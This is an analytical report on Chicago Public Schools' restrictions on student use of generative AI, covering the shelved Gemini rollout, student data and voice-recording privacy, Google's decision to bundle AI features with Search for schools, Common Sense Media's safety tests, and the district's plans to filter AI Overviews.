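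Brizard and CPS are talking about different gaps. The district can make access equal during the school day by blocking AI for all students, but it cannot equalize access on evenings and weekends. If wealthier families also teach their children to use AI well, the block could widen the gap between those children and their classmates. If AI at home mainly leads students to skip their homework, it is less clear which students end up worse off. Neither Brizard nor CPS has offered measurements from Chicago.

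### Student data

Privacy is a strong reason to block products the district has no agreement with. A student asking ChatGPT for help with a personal essay might type in a family member's illness or immigration status. CPS advises users to assume that a company will train its models on whatever they enter, and that the information could become public, unless they have explicitly learned otherwise.

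Privacy is a weaker reason to keep Gemini from students. CPS's agreement with Google already covers staff use of the chatbot and, as with the district's other approved tools, prohibits training AI on users' conversations. Boston cites the same protection as a reason for letting students use Gemini.

Some privacy concerns remain even with a good contract. Children may tell a chatbot things that teachers wouldn't tell it, and a tool with a memory stores what they say. Illinois Families for Public Schools (IL-FPS), the parent group campaigning for a halt to generative AI in the district, wants to know how much student data CPS is already sharing with Google, Eng reported in August. Privacy can explain why the district blocks ChatGPT and Claude, but the district must rely on one of its other reasons to explain why teachers may use Gemini and students may not.

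### The case against a block

The district's block doesn't stop students from using chatbots at home. In a 2025 poll by Quizlet, which sells study software, 89 percent of high school and college students said they used AI for school, up from 77 percent the year before, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025). CPS acknowledges on its student access page that many students may have these tools at home, and asks teachers to guide those students. It treats home use as a reason to teach students about AI without giving them accounts.

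Home use can also be an argument for the block, because students who use AI for word problems in the evening may practice without help only at school. But teachers can arrange that practice with paper and closed laptops, without a district block.

New York City blocked ChatGPT soon after the chatbot's release, citing cheating, but had changed course by May 2023, as Klein (2023) reported in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*. The city restricted AI again in 2026, for broader reasons. According to New York City Public Schools' *AI and Screen Time Policy Updates*, AI can give students false or biased information and let them skip thinking they need to do themselves.

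Students with special needs and those learning English could lose more from the block than others. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of CPS who now leads the education program at the Aspen Institute, a think tank, told Axios that technology brings these students "a lot of benefits" because teachers can use it to adapt lessons. Google says English learners in Miami-Dade use Gemini for instant translations and definitions.

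A district can address this objection by making exceptions. New York's policy does not apply to assistive technology in a disabled student's individual education plan, and English learners keep access to other tools they need. CPS lists no such exceptions on its student access page. Its students may still get translation or read-aloud software through the EdTech Catalog, but a clear exemption would spare teachers from guessing which tools are allowed.

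Jackson objects to the three-year ban that IL-FPS wants, which would cover teachers too, mainly because she thinks schools have a duty to teach students how to use AI. "I think an outright ban is unproductive," she told Chalkbeat. She argued that students who never learn to use these tools well will be at a disadvantage compared with those in better-resourced districts. Her own position is not far from the district's. She called many educational technology products "junk", worried about how companies use student data, and said this was a moment to step back and put guardrails in place.

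CPS says it can teach AI literacy without giving students individual access. It believes students should learn how AI works before they learn to use a particular tool. It offers material on this in Skyline, its own curriculum, alongside the teacher-led and computer-free lessons. The district told Chalkbeat that a group of high school students also designed an AI council and drafted a Student AI Playbook over the summer of 2026.

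This answer is reasonable for most of what students need to know. A class can learn that chatbots invent facts by watching a teacher catch one doing it. The answer is less convincing when it comes to preparing students to use AI alone. A student who watches a teacher ask a chatbot for an explanation gets no practice in doing the same at home, where the chatbot could just as easily write the whole essay. None of the experiments described above compared classroom demonstrations with supervised practice, so they support neither Jackson nor CPS on this question.

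Either approach depends on students actually getting lessons in AI literacy. Torney told Jiang that most teenagers have probably never talked with a teacher about what it means to be AI literate. More than half of the teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI. CPS does have written guidance, but that does not show how many of its students have had such lessons.

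### What better products would change

The complaint about guardrails would no longer apply if companies built chatbots that handled children of different ages safely and let districts verify it. Much of the privacy argument would also no longer apply to any company willing to sign the agreement CPS requires. Companies can change their age limits too. If Anthropic opened Claude to younger students with suitable protections, CPS would have to decide whether those students could use it, which Anthropic now decides.

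Pressure from schools and parents may get companies to change their products sooner. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who defends AI bans, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove their worst features. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown hopes that moratoriums will lead to ideas for safe school products, but thinks "we're just not even close" now. Bend, Oregon, is a small example. Parents there protested against MagicSchool's chatbot, Raina, and students can now use only a version with no personality and a neutral, robotic voice, according to OPB's *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (2026).

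Changes like that could reduce the emotional risks, since a chatbot's friendliness is partly a design choice. They would not remove the risk entirely, because some students may come to depend on a chatbot that is useful and easy to reach at any time, and a better product would be even more useful and easier to reach.

The harm to learning would be the hardest to fix, and better chatbots could make it worse because they are better at doing homework. The Turkish experiment suggests that a tutor limited to hints does less damage, but only while students stick to it. A student who wants the answer can get it from ChatGPT in another tab, so a district that gave its students a good AI tutor would still have a reason to block general chatbots on its network. Teachers would also need training to use the tutor well, which was one of the district's concerns when it dropped its Gemini plan in May.

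## The Gemini rollout that was planned and dropped

Until May 2026, CPS was considering a much looser policy for its high schools. It planned to turn on Gemini in students' Google Classroom accounts from the autumn, so that they could open the chatbot in the same place as their assignments. Officials later called this "an aspirational plan", according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026). Miami-Dade had already made a similar change, and in August 2025 Google said 100,000 high school students and teachers there had access.

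### The pilot at three schools

Some CPS employees had been using Gemini for at least a year. By April 2025 staff were building "Gems", reusable versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and documents, to help review curriculum materials, according to THE Journal's *4 Ways Schools Are Using Google AI Tools* (2025). They also used Gemini Notebook to understand district policies such as complex financial reporting requirements. This was office work by adults, so it gave CPS little idea of how students would use the chatbot for schoolwork.

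Before deciding on student access, CPS had teachers at three schools try Gemini in a program called Gemini Early Adopters, Eng reported. This appears to be the Gemini pilot on the district's public list, which names Google as a partner. CPS describes the pilot as a "comprehensive pilot program" to evaluate the AI tools in Google Classroom and Google's other school software before considering them for the whole district.

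CPS does not appear to have published any results. It credits the participants with helping it understand the "real impact" of the tools on school culture and teaching, but does not describe that impact. It has not named the three schools or given the number of teachers. The district's pilot procedure ends with a recommendation, so there may be unpublished findings.

The teachers tested Gemini without letting students use it. They could judge whether it helped them plan a lesson or whether its answers suited a tenth-grade class, but even a full report would leave open the main question of whether students would ask it for explanations or for finished homework. If CPS had gone straight from this pilot to every high school, the rollout would have been CPS's first real test of Gemini with students.

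### The decision in May

The district's AI committees questioned whether CPS was ready for the chatbot, and officials say they decided in May against the autumn rollout. The district told Chalkbeat that it had put the plan on hold after hearing from teachers, "to prioritize individual school readiness and educator training." Eng gives more weight to the committees. The two explanations are compatible, because the committees could have based their doubts on what the pilot teachers told them.

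Officials also told Chalkbeat that they had considered the plan only briefly. This seems somewhat inconsistent with a "comprehensive" pilot at three schools, unless they mean that they began the pilot first and discussed a full rollout only briefly afterward. CPS has not published a timeline showing which came first.

The reasons CPS gave for the May decision also differ from those on its web page about student access. On that page, CPS faults Google and the other companies for weak guardrails, which a district can't fix itself. In explaining the May decision, CPS emphasized its own teachers and schools, where a district can fix a lack of training over a summer or two.

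### What parents and teachers heard in August

CPS seems to have told few people about the decision. In early August the parent group IL-FPS began warning parents of a coming rollout, and on August 13 it put up an online tool for writing to the district. Cassie Creswell, a CPS parent and the group's executive director, said CPS was "on the verge" of equipping every high school student's Chromebook with a chatbot "that can do their homework for them", according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026).

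In that article, published on August 18, CPS spokesperson Mary Ann Fergus called the group's claims "inaccurate and highly misleading" and said the district was not installing chatbots for high schoolers. If CPS had dropped the plan in May, she was right about what would happen in the autumn. But Creswell was describing a plan that had existed a few months earlier, and CPS had not yet told its teachers that the plan had been dropped. They learned that same week, days before classes began on August 24.

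On August 12, the entry for Gemini on the district's AI Tools page included the words "Set to be Released for Back-to-School". A parent could easily have read this to mean that students would get the chatbot when school started.

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) was probably using those words to promise staff sample Gemini outputs by the start of school. They appear in a column headed "Exemplar Outputs", which is for samples of what a tool can produce. In the same column, the entry for Microsoft Copilot reads "No exemplar outputs", and the one for Gemini Notebook offers a podcast about judging instructional materials. Employees already had the Gemini chatbot, so CPS had no need to announce it to them.

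The district's page on student access, as it stood on the same day, supports this reading. Chicago Public Schools told teachers there that students had no direct access to generative AI at school, but said in the next sentence that parents "will be able to opt-out" of their children's access to it in the classroom. CPS may have meant lessons in which the teacher operates the AI, or it may have written the opt-out sentence when it still expected to give students accounts. Either way, a parent who had heard about a rollout could have found apparent confirmation on both pages.

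### Who caused the reversal

IL-FPS welcomed the news as a "rapid reversal". The group told Eng that it had begun sharing information about the rollout just over two weeks earlier, implying that its campaign had worked. Creswell later called the shelved plan an early win for the group's effort to restrict AI in the district. CPS maintains that it decided to drop the plan in May, about three months before parents began writing in.

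The available documents don't settle the matter. The most relevant is the CPS AI Access Overview, which covers who may use which AI tools. In it, CPS writes that it "has shifted" to a new approach to Gemini, so there was an earlier plan, but the passage that Eng quotes gives no date for the change. IL-FPS posted a copy online, and a timestamp in the file's web address corresponds to August 18, so CPS had written down the new approach by then, only five days after the group put up its letter-writing tool. The district's AI Tools page already linked to a document with the same title on August 12, though CPS could have revised the text between then and August 18.

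The timing fits both accounts. CPS could have canceled the plan in a day if enough parents had complained, because it only had to leave a setting off. It could also have decided in May and not announced it until the campaign made staying silent awkward. All the evidence for a May decision comes from statements CPS made after the dispute began, and nobody has produced a committee record or an email from that month.

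The district's version still seems more likely. CPS gave Eng and Chalkbeat the same month and broadly similar reasons, and a school system would normally settle this before the summer break. Google requires parental consent, so a late August launch would also have meant collecting it from tens of thousands of families, and neither IL-FPS nor the news coverage mentions any consent forms. The campaign may well have forced CPS to announce its decision, which was useful to parents who had been given no information, even if it didn't change the decision.

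IL-FPS also argued that the episode showed nobody at CPS was clearly in charge. Jennifer Jones, an IL-FPS board member, told the Chicago Board of Education on August 27 that responsibility for student data was spread across too many departments, and gave the "messy, confusing reversal" on Gemini as an example, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*. This criticism holds up whichever account of the timing is correct. Even if CPS did decide in May, it left teachers to plan for the new school year without knowing whether their students would have a chatbot.

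### The "future-readiness model"

CPS postponed student access to Gemini. The Access Overview calls the district's new approach a "future-readiness model", in which CPS discusses a possible rollout with each school separately and adapts it to that school's needs. Eng reported that CPS might still activate the chatbot for some schools during the 2026–27 school year.

CPS has not publicly explained how a school would qualify. Its reasons for the May decision suggest that it would look for trained teachers and a principal who wants the tool. It has not named any school that has applied or been accepted. In November, CBS News still reported a block on student accounts and did not mention exceptions.

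Unlike the original plan, starting with a few schools would let CPS see how students use Gemini before offering it more widely. CPS could compare their work with that of students at similar schools without the chatbot, and stop if the results were bad. But the first schools to be ready may be those with the most stable staff and the most time for training. CPS would then be giving the tool to students who already have advantages, even though "equitable use" is one of its stated concerns.

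Training would not fix the chatbot's own weaknesses either. Torney says that once Gemini is on, administrators cannot stop students from using it to talk about personal or mental health problems. He also notes that students can easily leave Guided Learning, and that the chatbot will then write a full essay on request. A well-prepared teacher might notice the essay but would be much less likely to notice a private conversation about self-harm. If CPS means what it says about guardrails, it should want Google to make changes before any of its schools turns Gemini on.

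Meltzer (2026), in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*, reported in November that Google had promised one such change, making Guided Learning the default for the chatbot in Google Classroom. This should help with students who use whatever opens first, but it will do less about those who want a finished essay unless Google also makes Guided Learning harder to leave.

### Why Amira stayed

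While high school students went without Gemini, many younger children continued to use Amira, an AI-supported reading tutor that processes recordings of them reading aloud. Fergus told Axios that students from kindergarten to eighth grade use it in many CPS elementary schools, and called it "evidence-based" and a supplement to other teaching. CPS also told Chalkbeat that Amira had shown promising results, but neither report includes figures from Chicago.

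CPS has a practical reason to treat the two products differently. Amira does one job, while students can ask Gemini for almost anything, including homework answers. Amira was also already part of reading instruction, so removing it would have taken a tool away from struggling readers. Local officials say Amira complies with the district's AI guidance.

Parents object mainly to the recordings. Creswell told the school board that the US Federal Trade Commission considers voice recordings to be biometric information, meaning data about a person's body that can identify them. Students can't change their voices if this data is stolen, as they could a password. She said the district's agreements for Amira and for Lexia English, another program that processes children's speech, contain no details about biometric data. Illinois Families for Public Schools wants CPS to stop collecting it from students,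 with tightly controlled exceptions for those with disabilities.

Her complaint about the agreements is specific, and CPS could answer it by publishing the missing terms. It does not show that Amira's maker has misused or lost a recording. But CPS cites student privacy as a reason for caution about AI, so it is awkward that the district is vague about recordings of five-year-olds' voices when it won't let seventeen-year-olds use a chatbot.

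Eng links to a report that the school superintendent in Los Alamos, New Mexico, asked the state's education secretary to pause the required use of Amira. In Chicago, the IL-FPS pledge on AI and screen time would probably affect Amira even if the program didn't count as generative AI, because the pledge separately bans collecting biometric data.

### Google's change to Gemini in Classroom

Google turned on the Gemini tab in Classroom for students under 18 in the same month that Chicago's teachers learned their students would not get chatbots. The change applied in districts that already gave students under 18 the Gemini chatbot or Gemini Notebook. Google had announced a similar default for the start of the 2025 school year but did not introduce it then, according to Torney.

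Administrators in those districts had to decide almost immediately whether to leave the tab on. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally get time to weigh a new feature before they adopt it. He objected to schools having to respond "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it." Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells online safety services to schools, compared the administrators' work to "whack-a-mole" because they have to find Gemini in each of the several Google products where it appears.

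Some schools learned of the change by accident, including Plymouth High School in Ohio, whose new principal, Michael Martin, read about it in a news story. He said Gemini was off at his school because the teachers as a whole had not been trained, which is close to the reason CPS gave in May. Yet on August 28, a social studies teacher there was already supervising students as they tried the Gemini app. The school may have made an exception for one class, and CPS has something similar in mind for whole schools.

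Chicago's students probably never saw the tab, since CPS had tested the Gemini app only with teachers and its guidance describes Gemini Notebook as a tool that teachers operate in front of the class. The district has not published its account settings, but its statements and the November reports of a block support this conclusion.

If CPS had gone ahead with its plan before August, it would have been among the districts that had to respond. It could face a similar problem if it now gives Gemini to one high school, since Google might later add features for the students who have it.

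## Google's condition: Search with AI features or no Search

Google announced its new terms for schools in a blog post on November 3, 2026. Once they take effect, a school that wants Google Search for its students will have to turn it on, and AI Overviews and AI Mode will be included. CPS can keep blocking the Gemini chatbot on student accounts, but Google gives it no way to offer Search without the AI features.

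### What Google announced

In the blog post passage that Schwartz quotes, Google promised to keep Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search "entirely off for K-12 student accounts" until administrators turn them on. Google did not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode there, or warn that a school could lose Search by refusing AI.

Google's condition became public in a *New York Times* interview with Chris Phillips, the company's vice president for education. Phillips said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", according to *Google Playing Hardball With Schools* (Barmann, 2026). If a district bans all use of AI, he said, its students "will not have access to search" and will see a message from their school that it isn't available.

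Many reporters took this to mean that schools had to accept all of Google's AI. AppleInsider's *If schools turn off Google's AI, Search dies with it* (2026) said that rejecting Gemini would cut students off from Search. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) gave a similar account, and TechSpot's *Google says schools that ban AI will also lose search* (2026) reported that schools would have to "fully embrace" Google's AI services.

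Later the same day, Google clarified on X that schools could keep Search without Gemini but not without the AI features in Search, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026). Google told the technology site Ars Technica that this was not a change of policy. The first announcement mostly supports that claim, since the blog post didn't make Search depend on Gemini and Phillips was talking about districts that ban AI completely. But Google had left reporters to work out the most important condition from one interview.

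The new default applies to student accounts that K-12 schools manage. It does not cover teachers' accounts or personal accounts that students use at home. Google announced no age limits within K-12, so a kindergartner and a high school senior would start with the same settings. Some of Google's other education settings depend on whether the school has designated a user as under 18. Google has not said whether the new default also covers seniors who have turned 18.

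Google also gave no start date for the change in its blog post. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reported that it would come "next year", and LA School Report gave January 2027. A January start would fall in the middle of Chicago's school year, after teachers have already planned lessons that use Search.

### The settings before and after

Even before November, Google did not offer schools a version of Search without AI features. An administrator at another school complained about this in *Feature Request*, a post on a Google forum. Google's support staff had confirmed that the administrator could block students from the Gemini app but not from AI Mode, which had a button on every Google Search page. Los Angeles later disabled AI Mode on student devices, so the support staff's advice either went out of date or didn't cover every method.

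A district could turn Search off with the old switch, and its students would still be able to search and see AI Overviews, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, a help page for administrators. Google treats users whose service is off much like people who haven't signed in, and doesn't use information from their accounts or save information to them. For school accounts, Google describes turning the service off as a way to control search history.

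A school had to block Google's website to remove Search completely. The Next Web reported in the summer that administrators could do this, but quoted Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education on why few would: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

Under the new terms, "off" should mean that students cannot use Google Search at all on their school accounts. The table shows what a student would see if the school added no filter of its own.

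| What the administrator turns on | Gemini chatbot | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | Unavailable | A message that Search is unavailable |
| Search only | Unavailable | Links, with AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Gemini only | Available | A message that Search is unavailable |
| Gemini and Search | Available | Links, with AI Overviews and AI Mode |

CPS would want a fifth row, in which the student gets links and nothing else.

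Reports also differ on how Guided Learning, the mode that leads students through a problem in steps, will fit into Search. *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology writer Al Landes, who describes it as one of two versions that a school can choose, the other being much like the Search that adults use. But Google says in its blog post that the feature starts automatically when its software recognizes certain requests for homework help. For example, a student who pastes in a complex physics problem would see prompts for working through it. Google's description is probably the better guide until it publishes the settings. The difference matters little for Chicago's rule, because Guided Learning is generative AI too.

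In August, administrators complained that Google had turned Gemini on in Classroom before they had considered it. The new default fixes that problem, because none of the four products will reach students until someone at the school allows it. But if a school misses Google's notices, its students will lose Search.

### The conflict with Chicago's rule

CPS wants to control generative AI wherever it appears, so its rule would allow a list of links but forbid a chatbot. But Google has administrators allow or forbid whole products, and it counts Search's links and AI answers as one product.

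*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reports that a biology student who googles "mitochondria" sees an AI Overview with a diagram and a short list of functions, which cites Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. The student could open either encyclopedia from the links below the overview. CPS does not object to those links, but it has told teachers that students have no direct access to generative AI at school.

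Until now, CPS has had little responsibility for AI Overviews, because Google added them to a search engine the district already used and no one in Chicago had to approve them. Under the new terms, a CPS administrator will have to turn on Search for students knowing that it includes generative AI, while keeping Gemini off because students aren't supposed to use generative AI.

CPS might argue that an AI Overview isn't "direct" access, since the student only asked for search results. That argument is reasonable for AI Overviews but not for AI Mode, where the student types questions to an AI and reads its replies. Asking a follow-up question on an AI Overview opens AI Mode, so CPS couldn't easily allow one and forbid the other without a technical barrier between them.

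If CPS turned on Search and changed nothing else, classroom practice would no longer match its rule. It could keep the rule by leaving Search off, but students and teachers would lose a research tool they use every day. It could also rewrite the rule to allow AI in search results, but then it would have to explain why an AI answer is acceptable in Search but not in Gemini. Its remaining option is to turn on Search and remove the AI with other software, as Los Angeles has reportedly done with an outside company's app (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Google's paragraph on the new controls doesn't mention such filters.

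Google's condition is hard to reconcile with its own age rules. The Next Web reported that Google restricts the models behind AI Mode by age in every other product. Google asks schools to get parental consent before a child uses the Gemini app, but a child can reach a Gemini model from an ordinary Search results page.

### Google's reasons

Google presents the change as giving schools more control. It wrote that it had listened to "schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers", and that it wanted school leaders to have "the control and confidence to use AI products in classrooms as they see fit." This explains why Google will leave the products off at first, but not why school leaders can't choose Search without AI.

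Google's only direct explanation is Phillips's statement that Search and AI are "deeply integrated." This is a weak technical argument against removing the AI answers. Google already leaves the AI Overview off many results pages, and it removes it from others when the user adds "-ai" to a query or chooses the "Web" filter. It could presumably make that filter permanent for student accounts. Phillips may have meant something broader, such as the AI that helps Google interpret queries and rank pages, which would be much harder to remove. But schools are asking Google to remove only the generated answers.

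Google also argues that its AI is good for students. In July, Google spokesman Davis Thomson called the AI features in Search "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn". In the November blog post, Google wrote that AI products should support "productive struggle", meaning that the work should challenge students without overwhelming them so much that they give up. Barmann reported that teachers will be able to review students' chatbot transcripts under Guided Learning. A school that found these reasons convincing would turn on AI in Search without Google making it a condition of using Search.

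When Eng asked why schools couldn't have Search without AI, Google referred her to the blog post, which doesn't answer the question. In 2025 she had asked Google why users in general couldn't turn off AI Overviews permanently. Mara Harris, a Google representative, replied that people find the overviews "so helpful that they come back and search on Google more often."

### Explanations from outside Google

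Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade before leaving in 2022, thinks the company may be protecting itself in court. Online publishers had brought antitrust suits against Google, saying AI Overviews hurt their business. They had to convince the court that AI Overviews were a separate product from Search, according to NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Pizzo said the judge found that the two were one integrated product and dismissed the cases. If Google now gave schools an off switch, future opponents could use it as evidence that the products can be separated.

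Google had refused to provide a switch well before the ruling, so the ruling can't be its original reason, although the pending lawsuits might have made Google cautious. The timing of the announcement does fit, since Google had won the dismissals about a month earlier, and Phillips's phrase "deeply integrated" is close to the finding Pizzo describes. The "Web" filter already shows that Google can serve results without AI answers, though an official switch for schools would be stronger evidence.

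The refusal also carries a legal risk. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using "its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". A company worried only about antitrust law would have to weigh that risk against the one Pizzo describes. Pizzo left Google four years before the decision, so her theory is an informed guess. Antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced by it but didn't rule it out. Google did not answer NPR's questions about a connection.

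Cost is a weaker explanation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media has suggested that Google may use a less resource-intensive model for AI Overviews because so many people see them, Grabenstein reported. But Torney was trying to explain why the summaries performed worse than Google's other AI products, and he said "We don't know". Saving money would, if anything, be a reason to let schools turn the summaries off, because Google would have fewer to generate. Google has also acknowledged to investors that chatbot-based search earns less than traditional search, according to TechSpot. Maintaining another version of Search for schools would cost something, but Google has not given that as a reason.

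Many critics think Google wants to get students used to its AI. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an education technology critic who said Google was doing what it could "to try and force people to use AI", and that this made sense for the business but not for learning. According to TechSpot, Google may be trying to gain ground on the better-known ChatGPT. More than 150 million students, teachers and other education workers use Google Classroom, so schools are an obvious place to look for new users.

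Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, argued on November 13 that the timing was "not coincidental", because the country's two largest districts had just restricted AI. Merod quotes her calling the announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage. The restrictions did come first, but that fits Google's account equally well, because a company responding to school officials' concerns would also have acted after the officials raised them.

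The simplest version of the market-share theory, that Google mainly wants more students to use Gemini, doesn't fit the announcement well, because Google turns the chatbot off by default and lets schools keep Search without it. The theory better explains the AI features inside Search. Google gains users for AI Overviews and AI Mode whenever a school decides it needs the search engine, and Harris's answer in 2025 shows that Google values these features for bringing people back. Barmann expects chatbots or similar products to replace search engines before long. If Google expects the same, it has little reason to build a version of Search without AI.

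Google probably already had a policy of keeping AI in Search and declined to make an exception for schools. It doesn't let adults turn off AI Overviews permanently either, and that refusal is well documented and older than any school moratorium. Tsai quotes an online commenter who complains of a similar arrangement in Gmail, where turning off generative AI also turns off older features such as the smart inbox, though one comment is weak evidence. If so, Google's interest in getting people to use AI would explain the policy, and legal caution could be another reason not to change it.

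Hank Thiele, superintendent of an Illinois high school district, who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades, mostly blames Google's messaging. He told NPR that the "AI or nothing" approach may have badly damaged schools' trust in Google, and that the company should have said "Our bad." Poor messaging may explain the first day's confusion over Gemini, but a better announcement would still have left CPS without an AI-free Search.

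### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested the AI in Search a few months before the announcement, running more than 2,600 searches between May 19 and June 1, 2026. It published the results on July 15 and rated both AI Overviews and AI Mode "Unacceptable", its worst rating.

According to Klein (2026), in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*, the testers posed as an 11-year-old with a parent-managed account and a 15-year-old whose account was not parent-managed. Both accounts had SafeSearch on. The testers asked factual questions, requested homework help, and typed things that a child in trouble might type, including signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and drug use. They also checked 2,100 of the sources that Google's AI cited.

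The emotional-safety results were the most serious. Grabenstein reported that AI Overviews missed 29 percent of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones. One tester wrote about not needing a Gmail account "after im gone" and asked how a parent could get into it. The AI Overview explained how to set up access for the parent without recognizing the warning. Some answers sent children with eating disorders to a helpline that had closed in 2023, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

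AI Mode did somewhat better than AI Overviews at spotting danger. When a user on a child's account disclosed drug or alcohol use, AI Mode gave a hotline or medical referral 77 percent of the time and AI Overviews 63 percent. But when a 15-year-old reported drinking every day, AI Mode gave tips for getting over a hangover. Torney said Google's other Gemini products more consistently directed young people at risk of self-harm to a trusted adult, so he considers the weaker performance in Search "a design choice."

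The clearest result was on homework. The testers gave AI Mode 180 assignments, a mix of mathematics problem sets and humanities essays, and it completed all of them. Torney told Klein that AI Mode never avoided doing the work, while Google's Gemini apps sometimes did and might suggest working through the problem together instead.

When testers repeated a history question, they got a substantially different answer 43 percent of the time. Common Sense Media also reported that more than a quarter of the citations led to forums and social media posts. Klein says about a third led to sources without editorial accountability, possibly because she uses a broader category that includes YouTube videos.

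Google said it could not reproduce many of the results and that its own tests produced better answers. It called the searches "contrived" and unlike the way people search. It added that many of the statements were ambiguous, and that assuming a mental health crisis could do harm. Google said mental health experts had helped it decide how to direct people to support.

Google's objection that the queries were contrived is fair for the crisis searches. Testers chose them to find failures, so the percentages can't show how often real children get a dangerous answer. eWeek also notes that the test does not establish that Search routinely harms children. Google had trouble reproducing the answers, but if the same question often gets different answers, a good response to a repeated search doesn't show that the bad one never appeared. The objection about contrived queries hardly applies to homework,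 since pasting an assignment into Google is normal for a student.

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protections for children, which is a reason to read its rating with some care. Its institute also takes money from the AI industry, including makers of some products it tests, but says it has complete editorial independence. The published figures are more useful than the "Unacceptable" rating because a district can use them to decide which failures matter.

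The institute recommended that Google turn off the AI features in Search by default for minors and let schools and families control them. Google's November terms meet part of the first recommendation, but they do so by turning off the links as well. They do not meet the second, because a school still cannot control the AI features separately from the links.

### Whether the district's reasons apply to Search

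CPS worries that students will let a chatbot do their thinking, and in the homework test AI Mode did every assignment it was given. A student who can't open Gemini at school could get the same essay from a tab in Search.

AI Overviews pose a smaller risk to learning. A few bullet points about mitochondria can't replace an essay, and students copied from encyclopedias long before AI. Critics cited by Eng worry that students lose practice in finding and checking answers. An analysis she cites found that AI Overviews are wrong about 10 percent of the time, so a student who read ten for a project would on average meet one wrong answer, and would have learned little about how to spot it. This is a sensible reason for caution, but the experiments on AI and learning mostly tested chatbots that explain topics or solve problems, so they provide little evidence about short summaries.

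The emotional-safety case against the AI in Search is at least as strong as the case against Gemini. Common Sense Media rates the school version of Gemini "High Risk" and the AI in Search "Unacceptable". By those ratings, CPS has blocked the safer product and left the other available to students. The testers apparently used ordinary children's accounts, not school accounts, so Chicago's students might see somewhat different answers. But SafeSearch was on in the tests too, and CPS has no evidence that school accounts get safer answers.

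Removing the AI would not make Search safe for a child in crisis. A page of ordinary links may also miss a veiled remark about suicide or lead to a harmful forum, and the institute's main published figures don't compare such pages with AI answers. The figures still support the district's complaint that companies have not built adequate guardrails, because Google presents the AI's answer as its own response and places it above everything else.

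Privacy is a weaker reason here. Students have typed private questions into Google for years, and Google receives those questions whether or not it shows an AI summary. AI Mode could still lead students to reveal more, since its conversational format encourages follow-up questions.

If Guided Learning works as Google describes, AI Mode would lead a student through a problem that it solved outright in the spring tests, which could weaken the district's case on homework. But the feature depends on recognizing homework, and it will miss some. It also wouldn't fix the failures in the crisis searches, because a child who types a remark about suicide isn't asking for help with an assignment.

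## How the district has responded to Google's condition

CPS has so far tried to keep Google Search without the AI. At the start of December, it had not accepted Google's condition or stopped using Search. It was updating its own web filters to remove AI Overviews and had begun looking at other search engines.

### What the district said in November

On November 9, six days after Google's announcement, CPS officials told Eng that they had not yet decided how to respond. Two days later, a spokesperson told Seminera that the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" the AI Overview at the top of Google searches. The district would "look to other search solutions" if it could not give students Search without the feature.

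The next day, TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) presented this as a much firmer refusal. It opens by reporting that CPS will "simply use a different search solution", although it later quotes the full statement and acknowledges that the district had not yet responded to Google. The headline overstates what CPS said, because the district's first choice was to keep Google Search, and it would look elsewhere only if it failed to remove the AI. The spokesperson was also answering a reporter, and neither article mentions any message from CPS to Google.

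The headline is partly right, though. CPS's statement implies that it would leave Google Search rather than accept the AI Overviews if it can't get rid of them. But "look to" is a loose commitment, and CPS did not name a replacement or set a date for switching.

The spokesperson also didn't mention AI Mode. For a district that blocks chatbots, AI Mode is a bigger problem than the summaries, because students could still open a chatbot from Search with one click if a filter removed only the summaries.

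### The committee meeting of December 3

Board member Karen Zaccor asked for an update at the board's Student Success Committee meeting on December 3. Wagner replied that his office would update its filtering systems that night, test the changes over the next week and then use them across the district, Kelleher reported.

Wagner also said that his office had begun to explore search engines other than Google's. "We're already having some conversations with some of the folks out there," he told the committee, without naming any of them. In November CPS had presented a new search engine as a fallback. By December it was working on the filter and a new search engine at the same time, which makes sense if Google's terms take effect in January and the filter might not work.

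The policy that CPS is writing with the Council of the Great City Schools will go to the board. Wagner gave no date for it, but the board elected in November takes office in January and will probably vote on it. Kelleher heard no mention of a moratorium at the meeting. CPS does not seem to be waiting for the policy before filtering Search.

The week of testing was due to end around December 10, so there were no results to report in early December. A good result would show only that the filter works on Google's current results page.

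### Accepting the AI features

The technology office's easiest option would be to turn on Search without changing it. Students would see the same results page as adults. CPS wouldn't have to buy or maintain any software, and teachers could keep their research lessons.

The burden would fall on classrooms. Amanda Kordeliski, who directs libraries for the school district in Norman, Oklahoma, and is president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that AI Overviews give students more work because students have to find the errors. "Kids get really frustrated," she said. She was describing her own experience. A student who doesn't check would save time but may hand in a wrong answer.

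Google's AI search features failed Common Sense Media's tests in all five categories of severe harm, according to Torney. Offering AI Mode would also break the district's rule against direct access.

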